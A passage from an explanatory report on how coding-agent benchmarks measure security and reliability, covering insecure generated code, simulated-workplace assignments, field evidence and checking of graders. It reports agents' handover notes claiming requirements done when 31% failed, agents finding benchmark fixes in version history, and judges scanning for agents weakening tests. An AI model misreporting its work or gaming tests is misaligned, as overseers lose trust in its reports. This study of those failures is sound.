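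An obvious repair is to delete every `../` from the name. That stops the first attack, but an attacker can send `....//settings.env` instead. Deleting the `../` in the middle leaves `../settings.env`. A sound repair works out the final location first and then checks it:

```python
def download(name):
    path = (REPORTS / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(REPORTS):
        raise PermissionError("outside the reports folder")
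    return path.read_bytes()
```

All three versions pass the same functional tests, but even the last one lets any visitor download anyone's report. Whether that is a security hole depends on who is supposed to see the reports, which isn't stated in the request.

### Benchmarks with two scores

The benchmarks report how many programs both work and resist attack. A security score means little by itself, because a program that refused every download would resist every attack.

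BaxBench, from 2025, asks models to write the server side of a web application from scratch. Its 392 tasks pair each of 28 applications with each of 14 programming frameworks. Experts wrote attacks that run against the finished application. OpenAI's o1 had the best functional score, 62%. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 features from 100 existing Python projects. A programmer had written each feature with a security hole, which the project later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and had a model write a request for it that didn't mention security. The project's older tests check whether the new code works, and the tests added with the fix check whether it is secure. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, which produced working code most often, did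 so for 57.0% of the tasks. Its code was both working and secure for 11.8%, so 79% of its working programs were vulnerable.

One of these was a password check for Django. The secure version does a dummy calculation when an account has no usable password, so that every answer takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately in that case. It gave the right answer, but an attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames exist.

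The security company Endor Labs has extended SusVibes to newer agents. The company's *Is AI coding safe?* reports that 62.6% of solutions from Codex with GPT-5.4 worked and 17.3% were secure. For Cursor with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 73.7% and 13.4%. Some agents had found the fix in the project's version history, so Endor Labs added a check for this.

In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 145 tasks from published vulnerabilities in 51 projects and replayed a real attack on each completed program. When six models, including GPT-5.4, saw only the file they had to complete, 56.9% of their programs worked, and 12.6% both worked and resisted the attack. The attack therefore succeeded against 78% of the working programs.

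*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes LSCBench, the October 2026 benchmark, which is built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability provides three tasks, in which the agent rewrites a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. An AI agent and five security experts wrote the tests. The functional tests had to pass on both the vulnerable and the repaired code, while the security tests had to fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the repaired code. The researchers also pasted the repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which don't affect how the code runs, and dropped any task whose security tests then passed. Some tests from an earlier collection could pass on such code because they only searched it for certain words.

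| Model | Works | Works and resists attack | Share of working programs that failed a security test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% |

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

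Of the 450 programs Claude Fable 5 wrote for LSCBench, 337 didn't work or could be attacked. Of those 337, 297 passed the functional tests, a false acceptance rate of 88%. The rate would be lower in ordinary projects, because every LSCBench task contains a security trap.

### Better function without better security

Kimi-K3 ranked first on function and last on security. The rank correlation between the two scores is only 0.09 across all six models, but 0.9 without Kimi-K3. The other five had similar shares of vulnerable programs, so their order on the combined score mostly reflects how often their code worked.

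The experts who examined Kimi-K3's failures found that it left out whatever the specification didn't mention. In one task, it wrote a feature for uploading settings, tested it with 33 checks of its own, and fixed a bug with damaged files. None of its checks used a malicious file, but the hidden tests did, and those files made the server run the attacker's commands.

In SusVibes, similarly, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the fewest tasks, but its code was secure most often on the tasks that all four models solved, at 30.4% compared with 18.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Gemini 3 Pro wrote much more working code than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored only 21.4% on this measure. These percentages are based on few cases, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 tasks with any one agent program.

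Results from security companies, which have an interest in finding problems, also show that models are better at writing working code than secure code. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a Checkmarx-funded study. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, solved 83 to 95% of 200 tasks, up from 44 to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24 to 36% of the answers were also secure.

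Veracode tests short programs, and only for security. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the average pass rate on these tests rose from 56% to 62% in October 2026, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol tied for first place at 73%. Nearly all the gain was in one of the four kinds of flaw Veracode tests for. The pass rate was still only 18% for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run code in other visitors' browsers.

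In LSCBench, too, the results depend on the kind of flaw. Agents did best on memory errors, where 34% of their programs worked and were secure. A programmer can often prevent these errors by adding a check where they would occur, such as whether a list is empty. For path traversal, the figure was 23%. For flaws that reveal private information, it was 0.7%, probably because the agent has to know which information is private.

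### What a security reminder changes

Wu and colleagues repeated the test with four models, adding one sentence to each task to ask for code that was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Works | Works and resists attack | Share of working programs that failed a security test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% | 72% → 47% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% | 75% → 59% |
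| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% | 76% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% | 76% → 73% |

Three of the four models, then, could write the secure version but usually didn't unless asked, so many of their original failures were not due to a lack of ability.

Earlier experiments found much smaller effects. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, a security reminder raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure from 12.6% to 13.9%. It also lowered the share that worked, secure or not, from 56.9% to 55.1%, because some programs began to reject harmless input. The SusVibes agents had a general reminder from the start. When Claude 4 Sonnet also had to pick the most likely weaknesses from a list before it began, its secure solutions rose from 22 to 27 of the 186 tasks, but its functional score fell from 57% to 50%. When it was told the actual weakness, it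 produced 28 secure solutions and had a functional score of 55.4%.

The LSCBench models are newer, which may explain much of the difference. They also ran at their highest reasoning settings and could test their code, whereas the models that Yu and colleagues reminded had to answer without running theirs.

Reminding a model to write secure code doesn't tell it security rules it doesn't know. One of the tasks by Yu and colleagues comes from OpenEMR, a program for medical records, and asks for a page that changes a patient's record. The permission needed to make that change appears only in another file. When the models were given general security advice, some of their programs checked only that the user was logged in, so they didn't stop an attacker who was logged in. Others required administrator rights, which locked out the doctor in the functional tests. One of 18 attempts was secure. When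 the researchers showed the models the relevant code from elsewhere in the project, 12 of 18 attempts were secure. Across all 145 tasks, showing such code raised the share of secure attempts from 12.6% to 24.8%.

Insecure code already in a project can also lead agents to write insecure code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents the same C and C++ tasks in two versions of each project, one where similar code elsewhere included a safety check and one where it didn't. Without the check, the agents' own code was secure 35 percentage points less often on average. Telling them to be careful reduced this effect but didn't remove it. When asked to review their vulnerable code for bugs, however, the agents identified the flaw in 70% of cases. A separate review may therefore catch many vulnerabilities, but the agents reviewed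 only vulnerable code, so the figure doesn't show how often they would raise false alarms.

### Are the security tests fair?

An agent can fail a security test because the specification leaves out the rule being tested. In one LSCBench task, agents had to write a function for LocalAI, a program that runs AI models. The function fetches whatever an address points to, and if the address starts with `file://`, it reads a file from the server's own disk. The project's real fix allows only files in the models folder, but the specification doesn't mention this limit, and none of the six agents added it. GPT-5.6 Sol's version passed all 12 functional tests and failed all 11 security tests, which included a request for `/etc/passwd`. A competent developer would probably realize that strangers shouldn't be able to read the whole disk, but might not guess which folder to allow.

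Yu and colleagues checked where a programmer could have learned each security requirement. In 38 of the 145 tasks, the request and the file being edited were enough to infer it. Another 99 tasks also required other code from the project, and in the remaining 8 even that wasn't enough. The 12.6% score is therefore partly unfair, since those models saw only one file. But when models also saw the relevant code, they still wrote secure programs just 24.8% of the time, even though the requirement was impossible to infer in only 8 tasks.

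The original programmers would score zero on security in SusVibes, because Zhao and colleagues chose only features that people had first written with a security hole. The other benchmarks built from past vulnerabilities have a similar bias, so their results don't show that AI writes less secure code than people do, or that three quarters of all AI-written code is vulnerable. The bias may also affect the models' answers. The LSCBench experts found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's published code from memory, including the hole. This lowers their scores, although memorized code can raise a model's score on SWE-bench Verified.

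The closest thing to a human baseline comes from Yu and colleagues, who had security experts write their own solution to each task before seeing the official fix. These solutions passed both kinds of test in 143 of 145 tasks, which shows that the tasks are solvable and the tests accept more than one solution. But the experts were building a security benchmark and knew to look for a vulnerability, so ordinary developers would probably do worse. None of the three benchmarks built from past vulnerabilities reports results for ordinary developers on its tasks.

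Security tests can also reject secure code. Reviewers of SusVibes found that 6.5% of its security tests were tied to the original fix and that another 44% might reject some secure alternatives. The researchers had these tests rewritten and removed 14 of the original 200 tasks.

Passing the tests doesn't prove that a program is safe either. For 40 tasks, Yu and colleagues wrote three variations of the attack, similar to sending `....//` instead of `../`. These broke 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original. A program may also have a different kind of vulnerability from the one its task covers. The final version of `download` would withstand every path traversal attack in this section but would still give any user's report to whoever requested it.

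## Company-style assignments and code in real use

A benchmark usually gives the whole request in one piece of text, while a programmer in a company may get two sentences and have to find out the rest from colleagues, old documents and the code itself. Several benchmarks from late 2026 imitate this, and even the best agents rarely finish the large programming assignments in them. There is less evidence from real companies, and so far it doesn't clearly show that AI-written changes need more repairs than other changes once reviewers have accepted them.

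### A new employee with 26 colleagues

*SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a coding agent in a simulated software company. The agent gets a short handover text and can search a project board, documents, chat logs and old code changes. It can also write to 26 colleagues, but each knows only part of what the agent needs. Some of the evidence conflicts. Hidden tests then check the code.

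An agent might be assigned to add discount codes to an online shop. The product manager knows that codes expire. Someone in finance knows that they expire at midnight in the customer's time zone, and an old chat contains the decision that a refund makes a used code valid again. An agent that never asks about these rules will build discount codes that work in a demonstration but may mishandle time zones and refunds in real use.

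The benchmark has 101 assignments, each in a different open-source project. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requirements for an assignment are spread over six colleagues on average and that the agent has eight hours. The average reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines of code in 60 files, whereas the gold patch for Django's username bug changed two lines. An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass.

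| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one. DeepSeek V4 Pro rarely wrote to its colleagues and obtained about 2% of the requirements they held.

Lei and colleagues examined runs of Claude Opus 5.5 and found that it lost requirements at every stage. It sent 93% of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64% of the information its colleagues had. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never returned to the question. It also lost many requirements after obtaining them. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% involved one that the agent had already obtained.

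The agent also had to write a handover note. Claude Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as done, but 255 of these (31%) failed their tests. For an employer, these incorrect reports may be worse than the unfinished work, because a busy manager will read the note and not the code.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, simulates all the colleagues, and real colleagues might be more helpful or less patient. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, classified what the agent did in each run, so the breakdown by stage is less certain than the test results.

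### How 63% of the tests can mean 8% of the assignments

A model that passes an average of 63% of the tests per assignment could complete many assignments or none. Out of 100 assignments, it would complete 63 if it passed every test on those and none on the rest, but it would complete none if it passed 63% of the tests on each.

As an illustration, suppose each assignment had five or six checks, and a model passed each one with a probability of 0.63, independently of the others. It would complete an assignment only by passing all of them:

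$$0.63^5 \approx 0.099 \qquad 0.63^6 \approx 0.063$$

That leaves 6 to 10% of the assignments complete, about the same share as the two leading models completed. Seed Evolving's result also fits this calculation, since 0.391<sup>5</sup> is 0.9% and it completed one of 101 assignments, or about 1%.

The fit is partly luck. Assignments this large probably have far more than six tests, and if 20 tests were independent, the formula would give about one completed assignment in 10,000. But tests aren't independent, since a program that gets the expiry time wrong may fail ten of them at once. "Five or six" is therefore at best a rough count of the separate things that can go wrong.

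One experiment doesn't fit the formula. Lei and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving all the requirements in writing at the start, and both models' test pass rates rose by about 16 percentage points, to just under 79% for GPT-6 Astra. By the formula, with five or six independent checks, GPT-6 Astra's completion rate should have risen to between 24 and 31%, but it didn't rise.

This can happen if the extra information mostly helps with assignments that the agent still fails for other reasons. Suppose the discount assignment has six requirements, and the extra information helps the agent meet five instead of four. Its score rises from 67% to 83%, but the assignment is still incomplete. So the scattered information explains part of the low test score, but probably little of the low completion rate.

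Which of the two figures matters more depends on whether an engineer will finish the work. Code that meets five of six requirements can save her days, as long as she can find out which one is missing. If the company deploys the code without checking it, customers will run into the missing requirement.

Requiring full completion magnifies the effect of mistakes in the tests. If each test had a 1% chance of rejecting correct behaviour and each assignment had 60 tests, a perfect program would complete only about 55% of the assignments (0.99<sup>60</sup>). A completion rate of 8% is too low for such mistakes to be the main explanation, but they could be part of it.

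SWE-CoWork also has no human score to compare with. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) compares its own benchmark of office work with nine others, including SWE-CoWork, and finds that only its own reports how people do on the same tasks. Few engineers could write 3,000 correct lines for an unfamiliar project in eight hours, so a person might also complete very few of SWE-CoWork's assignments.

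### Small failures that add up

Other recent benchmarks show the same difference between partial and full credit. *Stripe evals* (Prasad, Mak and Kurse, 2026) describes how the payments company Stripe tests coding agents on connecting a business to its service. A good integration handles failed payments, changed subscriptions and webhooks, which are messages Stripe sends to a business's server when something happens. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents scored 78.1% on average but met all the required checks in just 29.4% of their runs. An integration that takes payments correctly but ignores the message about a failed one could get most of the points and still let a shop send out goods that nobody has paid for.

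*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) has 100 tasks that working engineers wrote for large open-source projects, and it gives partial credit for each criterion met. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 67.3%. Each of the seven models attempted every task five times, and on 80 of the tasks no model got full credit all five times.

Failures also add up when an agent keeps working on the same code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives agents chains of 20 requests. A chain stays clean as long as the code passes the tests for each new request and still passes every test it passed before. The share of clean chains fell steadily, and for every model the risk of a first failure was at least as high in the last five requests as in the first five. Even a constant 5% risk per request would leave only 36% of chains clean after 20 requests, and a 10% risk would leave only 12%.

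These chains went wrong partly because agents tested what they had written instead of what the user had asked for, and treated passing their own tests as proof that they were done. Claude Opus 5.5's handover notes may have gone wrong for the same reason.

### Ten tasks from private codebases

All the SWE-CoWork projects are public, so a model may have seen their code in training. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) avoids this by using code licensed from other businesses, including code from an events app with over 200,000 users and a financial service that has processed over 100,000 bank statements.

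One task is to fix a billing system that leaves tax off every invoice. The system belongs to a platform that serves many businesses. Some set their own tax rate, some use an outside tax service to calculate the rate from the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers pay no tax, whichever option the business has chosen. If the tax service rejects an address, the program has to report the problem and still issue the invoice. After the customer pays, the program has to file the sale with the tax service under the same invoice number.

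An ordinary invoice for an ordinary customer exercises very little of this. The hard cases are combinations, such as an exempt customer of a business that uses the outside service, and partial failures, such as the refused address. The request mentions these cases, so they aren't hidden requirements, but the agent still has to find out how the existing code stores exemptions and addresses.

Specific Labs ran eight combinations of model and agent program eight times on each of ten tasks, for a total of 640 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra in Codex with 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Gemini CLI with 31.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%.

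Ten tasks are too few to say much about company code in general. Each system had 80 runs, and the first two systems are only four successes apart. Repeating the same tasks doesn't help much, because an agent may solve one task nearly every time and another never. If success rates vary by about 40 points from task to task, which is a guess, the choice of ten tasks alone gives a margin of error of about 25 points either way. The score of 38.8% would then be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 14% to 64%.

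Specific Labs is also a commercial publisher with an interest in showing that private code is harder for agents than public code. Using private code makes contamination less likely, but outsiders have a harder time checking whether the tests are fair. OpenAI and others found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro through such checks.

### One model, six scores

GPT-6 Astra was tested on most of these benchmarks, including the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. *Take It From Here* (2026) also tested it, on tasks in which agents take over an ongoing project and must work out from its history what a new request involves.

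| Benchmark | What the score counts | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Tasks solved, with all tested behaviour stated | 96.9% |
| *ExpertCrowd-SWE* | Average partial credit | 63.7% |
| *SWE-CoWork* | Fail-to-pass tests passed | 62.9% |
| Specific Labs | Tasks solved | 33.8% |
| *Take It From Here* | Requests completely delivered | 10.8% |
| *SWE-CoWork* | Assignments completed | 7.9% |

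A customer who saw only the first row would expect far too much of an agent on a large, vaguely described assignment, and one who saw only the last row would expect far too little on small, well-described bugs. The tasks differ in size, in how much the request leaves out, and in whether a single mistake fails the whole task. Some of the samples are also small. The 10.8% in *Take It From Here* is four of 37 requests.

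New benchmarks also tend to be hard on purpose, because a benchmark that the best models nearly solve at release is of little use for ranking them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, for example, kept only the tasks that current models found difficult. A low score on a new benchmark therefore partly reflects how its makers chose the tasks.

A strict all-or-nothing standard in a simulated workplace doesn't always produce scores near zero. In *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), which tests office work rather than programming, the agent works a nine-hour day, and the day counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing forbidden. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the 56 days, though 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

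*CoworkerBench* suggests that an agent can be unreliable by a strict standard and still be no less reliable than the employee it would replace. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 84% of the 100 office tasks at least once in three runs but only 50% every time. In one task, it sometimes offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it. Yet when 54 professionals worked the same days, the average agent outperformed them on everything except discretion, where it did about as well.

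### Users who push back

In ordinary use, people seldom stop at a coding agent's first answer. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) cites a study by Baumann and colleagues of real sessions with coding agents, in which 41% of the turns were pushback from the user. The agents evidently often did something users didn't want, but the users noticed and said so. A benchmark with a single attempt doesn't allow this feedback, so it may understate how good the code is by the time somebody merges it.

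Real requests can also be vaguer than the ones in benchmarks. Brehme and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, an old and small model, on one SWE-bench Verified task with a simulated user. Given the full bug report, the agent made the correct one-line fix. When the user gave only vague instructions, the agent still fixed the bug but rewrote so much other code that ten previously passing tests failed. A single task proves little, but a user who checked only the reported bug would miss this kind of damage.

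### What happens after the merge

The maintainers in METR's study judged patches before merging. What the code does afterwards matters more to a company, and the four common ways to measure that are all proxies.

*Reverts*, which undo merged changes, are easy to count, but a team may revert good code because a product launch has moved. Follow-up bug fixes are closer to what users experience, but a team that looks harder for bugs will fix more of them. Complexity can be measured automatically on every change, but it is only a sign of future trouble, and complicated code may work well. Incidents, such as outages or wrong charges, are the most direct measure of failure in real use, but they are also the rarest.

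Any of these needs a comparison with human-written changes, because people's code gets reverted and repaired too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the study of one company's accepted pull requests, made this comparison and found no sign of extra repairs after AI-written changes. Despite its limits, the study is the most relevant field evidence here, and it does not support the idea that merged AI code breaks more often.

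Accounts without a comparison can sound much worse. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* (2026) describes how HumanLayer, Horthy's company, let coding agents work unattended and ended up with a codebase it considered unmaintainable. That agrees with the steady decline over chains of requests in *BOBA*. But HumanLayer's business depends on the argument that agents need supervision, and many human teams have made codebases unmaintainable without using agents.

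### Which changes agents get to make

In Stripe's *Developer keynote*, a speaker said that the company's own agents, called minions, ship more than 1,000 pull requests to production every week, with people only reviewing and approving them. In Stripe's own benchmark, only 29.4% of runs passed every check. Apart from any difference in the models, Stripe can still use agents in production because engineers choose which tasks to give them and reviewers can reject the results.

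The effect of both can be large. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the same agent does two kinds of work for the same reviewers:

| | Routine edits | Large assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that are correct | 90% | 30% |
| Correct attempts that reviewers merge | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong attempts that reviewers merge | 20% | 20% |
| Merged changes that are wrong | 2% | 33% |

A company that delegates only routine edits to an AI agent could truthfully report that 98% of its merged AI changes are correct, even if the agent fails 70% of large assignments. If engineers keep the large assignments for themselves, comparing their code with the agent's is also unfair to them, because harder work needs more repairs. The bias can also favor the humans if teams give agents old bugs that nobody wants to fix, or if reviewers approve AI changes with less scrutiny because there are so many.

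The field evidence therefore does little to settle whether benchmark scores overstate reliability in production. Unlike benchmark scores, field data covers only the attempts that somebody chose to delegate, corrected along the way and then accepted. The finding at one company that merged AI changes needed no more repairs could mean that the agents are reliable, that their tasks were easy, or that reviewers caught the faults. Likewise, a high revert rate at another company wouldn't show that its model is worse than its benchmark scores suggest. Stricter tests and maintainers' reviews still provide better evidence that scores overstate what an agent can deliver alone.

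Incidents are the hardest evidence to interpret. An outage at a company that uses a lot of AI is evidence against AI-written code only if an official incident report identifies the change that caused it and names an agent as the author. Even a handful of such reports would not show how often AI-written changes cause outages, or whether they do so more often than human-written changes.

Comparing incident rates takes a lot of data. Suppose 1 in 1,000 human-written changes causes an incident, compared with 1.5 in 1,000 AI-written changes. A study would need about 78,000 changes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold. Few companies produce that many, but Stripe's engineers created more than 57,000 pull requests with AI assistance in March alone. At that pace, Stripe would have enough AI-assisted changes in about six weeks, provided it recorded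 how each change was written and which change caused each incident.

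## How an evaluation designer can find the gap

A benchmark's designer can measure much of the gap between proxy and target without waiting for customers to complain, mostly by checking the grader's verdicts by hand and trying to write wrong programs that pass the tests. Many designers skip basic checks. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility Matter*, surveyed 572 code benchmarks and found that 48% had no quality check, such as a manual review, and 64% ran each model only once.

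### Write down the target

The designer first writes down what a correct program must do. For the bill-splitting function, the designer could write, "The shares are whole cents and add up to the total. No two shares differ by more than one cent, and it doesn't matter who pays the extra cent. With zero people, the function raises an error."

This takes a few minutes for a small function and perhaps days for a large project, where someone has to ask the maintainers what they want. It exposes requirements that no test covers and tests that enforce something outside the target, such as a particular person paying the extra cent. It can't reveal a requirement that nobody thought of, such as refunds, which the description above leaves out.

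Cao and colleagues looked closely at 30 benchmarks, most of them highly cited. Three never specified which ability they measured, and nine didn't name a practical use.

### Have experts review passes and failures

Experts then judge a random sample of the programs that passed and another of those that failed, without knowing which model wrote them. This finds incorrect programs that passed (false acceptances) and correct programs that failed (false rejections). The samples must be random, because reviewing only suspicious or difficult tasks doesn't show how common errors are in the rest.

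Suppose a model passes 80% of a large benchmark, and experts find that 20 of 100 randomly chosen passes are wrong. The share of all programs that pass and are correct is then about

$$0.80 \times 0.80 = 0.64$$

The sample may overstate or understate the share of passing programs that are correct. The Wilson method, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a percentage, gives a 95% interval of 71 to 87% for that share. Multiplying both ends by 0.80, the pass rate, gives a range of roughly 57 to 69% for the share of all programs that are correct.

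The other 20% of programs failed. If a tenth of them were in fact correct, they add 2 percentage points, so 66% of the model's programs are correct and 34% are wrong. The false acceptance rate *a* is the share of wrong programs that passed, which is 16/34, or about 47%. This is much higher than the 20% of passes that were wrong.

Reviewing passing results reduces the uncertainty more than reviewing failing ones here, because there are four times as many passes. With 200 reviews, the best split is about 170 passes and 30 failures, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points, compared with 6 for an even split. Halving the margin takes four times as many reviews.

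Reviewers make mistakes that a larger sample doesn't correct. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, programmers recognized only about half of the incorrect assertions. If reviewers also caught only half of the wrong programs, finding 20 would mean that the sample contained 40, and the estimate would fall from 64% to 48%. A designer can measure how often reviewers miss errors by mixing programs with known bugs into the sample and counting how many the reviewers catch.

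Reviewers also can't always decide whether a program is correct. If they call 20 programs wrong and leave 30 undecided, between 50 and 80 are correct, and the result should be reported as a range of 40 to 64%. Wu and colleagues recommend publishing the undecided cases as undecided, along with the cost of the review.

Human review can take a lot of work. OpenAI had five engineers review each of 286 suspicious tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, for a total of 1,430 reviews, and the result still differed from that of the agent-assisted review. A human verdict on one patch also can't be reused for a slightly different one. Wang and colleagues, who compared agents' patches with gold patches, point out that a test that exposes the error can be run on every later patch.

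### Two models need two samples

Experts may have reviewed only Model A, which passes 80% of the tasks but has a corrected score of 64% because a fifth of its passes are wrong. Model B passes 76%. If the designer assumes that a fifth of B's passes are also wrong, B's corrected score is 61%, which is lower than A's. But if a separate review of 100 of B's passes finds only 10 wrong, B's corrected score is 68%, which is higher than A's.

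Even then, 100 reviews per model aren't enough to rank them. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from about −3 to +12 points. If the percentages stayed the same, excluding zero from the interval would take a little over 300 reviews per model. Reviewing both models' programs for the same tasks can reduce this number, because some tasks are hard for both.

In practice, a judge's error rates differ between the models it assesses. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three model judges assess patches from 35 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, then compared their verdicts with the test results. In Li's data, using a judge's error rates on an agent's old version to correct the new version's score raised the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

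A small change in the error rate can do a lot of damage. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of an old model's correct patches and 60% of its wrong ones. If *q* is the share of patches the judge accepts, the corrected score is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - 0.60}{0.90 - 0.60}$$

The new model is right half the time, but its bugs are subtler, so the judge accepts 70% of its wrong patches. The judge then accepts 80% of the model's patches overall, and the formula gives a score of 67% instead of 50%. A 10-point rise in the judge's acceptance rate for wrong patches has made the score 17 points too high.

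### Models as reviewers

Language models are much cheaper than experts, but Li's results show they can't simply take over the job. The models judged each patch by reading it and the bug report, without running anything. For the typical submission, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini accepted about 66% of the patches that had failed the tests, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. The models accepted more of the failed patches from stronger agents, even on the same tasks.

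Li attributes this to errors by the judges, but faulty tests may explain part of it. Many tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that reject correct patches. Strong agents write correct patches for those tasks more often, and a good judge should accept them. Consistent with this, the judges accepted more patches that had failed the tests on tasks that few agents had solved. Nobody has yet had people review the patches to find out how much of the pattern faulty tests explain.

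A judge in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) did better. On patches for 79 bugs in operating system kernels, it agreed about 90% of the time with people who had compared the patches with the developers' own fixes.

Models seem more useful for checking the benchmark's tasks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used five models to look for contradictions between each task's request, reference solution and grading script. In one task, the request is for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the script checks for the name "Foscarnet", so a program that follows the instructions fails. Auditing 50 biology tasks cost less than $15, and the models found 20 of the 24 problems that experts had independently corrected.

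Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, measured how often their auditor missed real problems and how often it reported false ones. On Terminal-Bench 2, it found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers had fixed on their own. People fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major problems it reported in various benchmarks.

Results were similar in *ReproBridge* (2026), where models checked attempts to reproduce machine-learning research. Two people reviewed 818 outcomes and found 39 invalid. Codex missed 8 of these and Claude missed 15, but each wrongly flagged only 4 of the 779 valid ones. On this evidence, a designer can use models to decide what experts should check first, but a benchmark may still be flawed even if the models find no problems.

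Asking judges narrow questions also helps. *TensorBench* (2026) used two judges to look for specific signs of cheating, such as an agent weakening an existing test. They could check for these signs by reading the changes, without working out whether the whole patch was correct.

### Write a second set of tests

Next, the designer has someone who hasn't seen the original tests write new ones from the written target. SpecBench and AgentSWE use held-out tests to check how well visible tests predict quality, and a second suite can check a benchmark's official tests in the same way. The reference solution must pass every new test. If many programs pass the first suite and fail the second, either the first is too weak or the second is too strict.

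*TestJack* automates this. A model lists the requirements in the request, looks for ones that a passing patch may violate and writes tests for them. The program keeps only the tests that the reference solution passes. A second model then removes any tests that check for anything the request doesn't require.

One passing patch in DeepSWE lets users assign to a list slice with a step. It fails on `a[::-1] = a`, which should reverse the list, because it overwrites items it still has to read. In another task, a compressed file had to be smaller than an earlier one, and a patch cut off the end of the file. The official test checked only the file's length, but a test that unpacked the file would have failed.

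The researchers checked 4,487 passing attempts by models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Rejected by new tests | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| All five benchmarks | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

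The high rate for DeepSWE is surprising because its tests were written from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks. Some of it may come from how the models interpreted the requests. A reduced version of TestJack examines up to three random attempts per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. It found 72% of the violations that the full version found, but the full version rejected only about half of the attempts that the reduced version rejected. The researchers mainly blame vague requests. A failed new test is therefore a reason to examine a program, but shouldn't count against it automatically.

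The cheaper version cost $4,037 on three benchmarks, or 15.4% of the full version's cost. The full version works out to about $9 per passing attempt.

### Generate inputs automatically

People and models tend to choose test inputs that seem natural to them. A program can instead generate thousands of random inputs and check that the outputs follow rules that must always hold. For the bill splitter, it could pick random totals and group sizes and check that the shares add up to the total, which would reveal the lost cent almost immediately. The designer can also use these inputs for differential testing, which means running the model's code and the reference solution on the same inputs and comparing their outputs.

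Luu reports in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that several programmers who tried random testing with AI agents immediately found bugs, including some that a model had missed when asked to look for them. These are anecdotes, but hardware companies have long used random testing. Luu's former employer, the chip designer Centaur, had about 1,000 machines generating and running tests for some 40 engineers.

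Random testing usually misses very rare bugs. If one input in a million triggers a bug, a tester needs about three million random inputs for a 95% chance of hitting it. Random testing also depends on someone choosing the right rule to check. For example, a test that only checks whether the shares of a split bill add up to the total would accept a program that charges the whole bill to one person.

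### Plant faults with mutation testing

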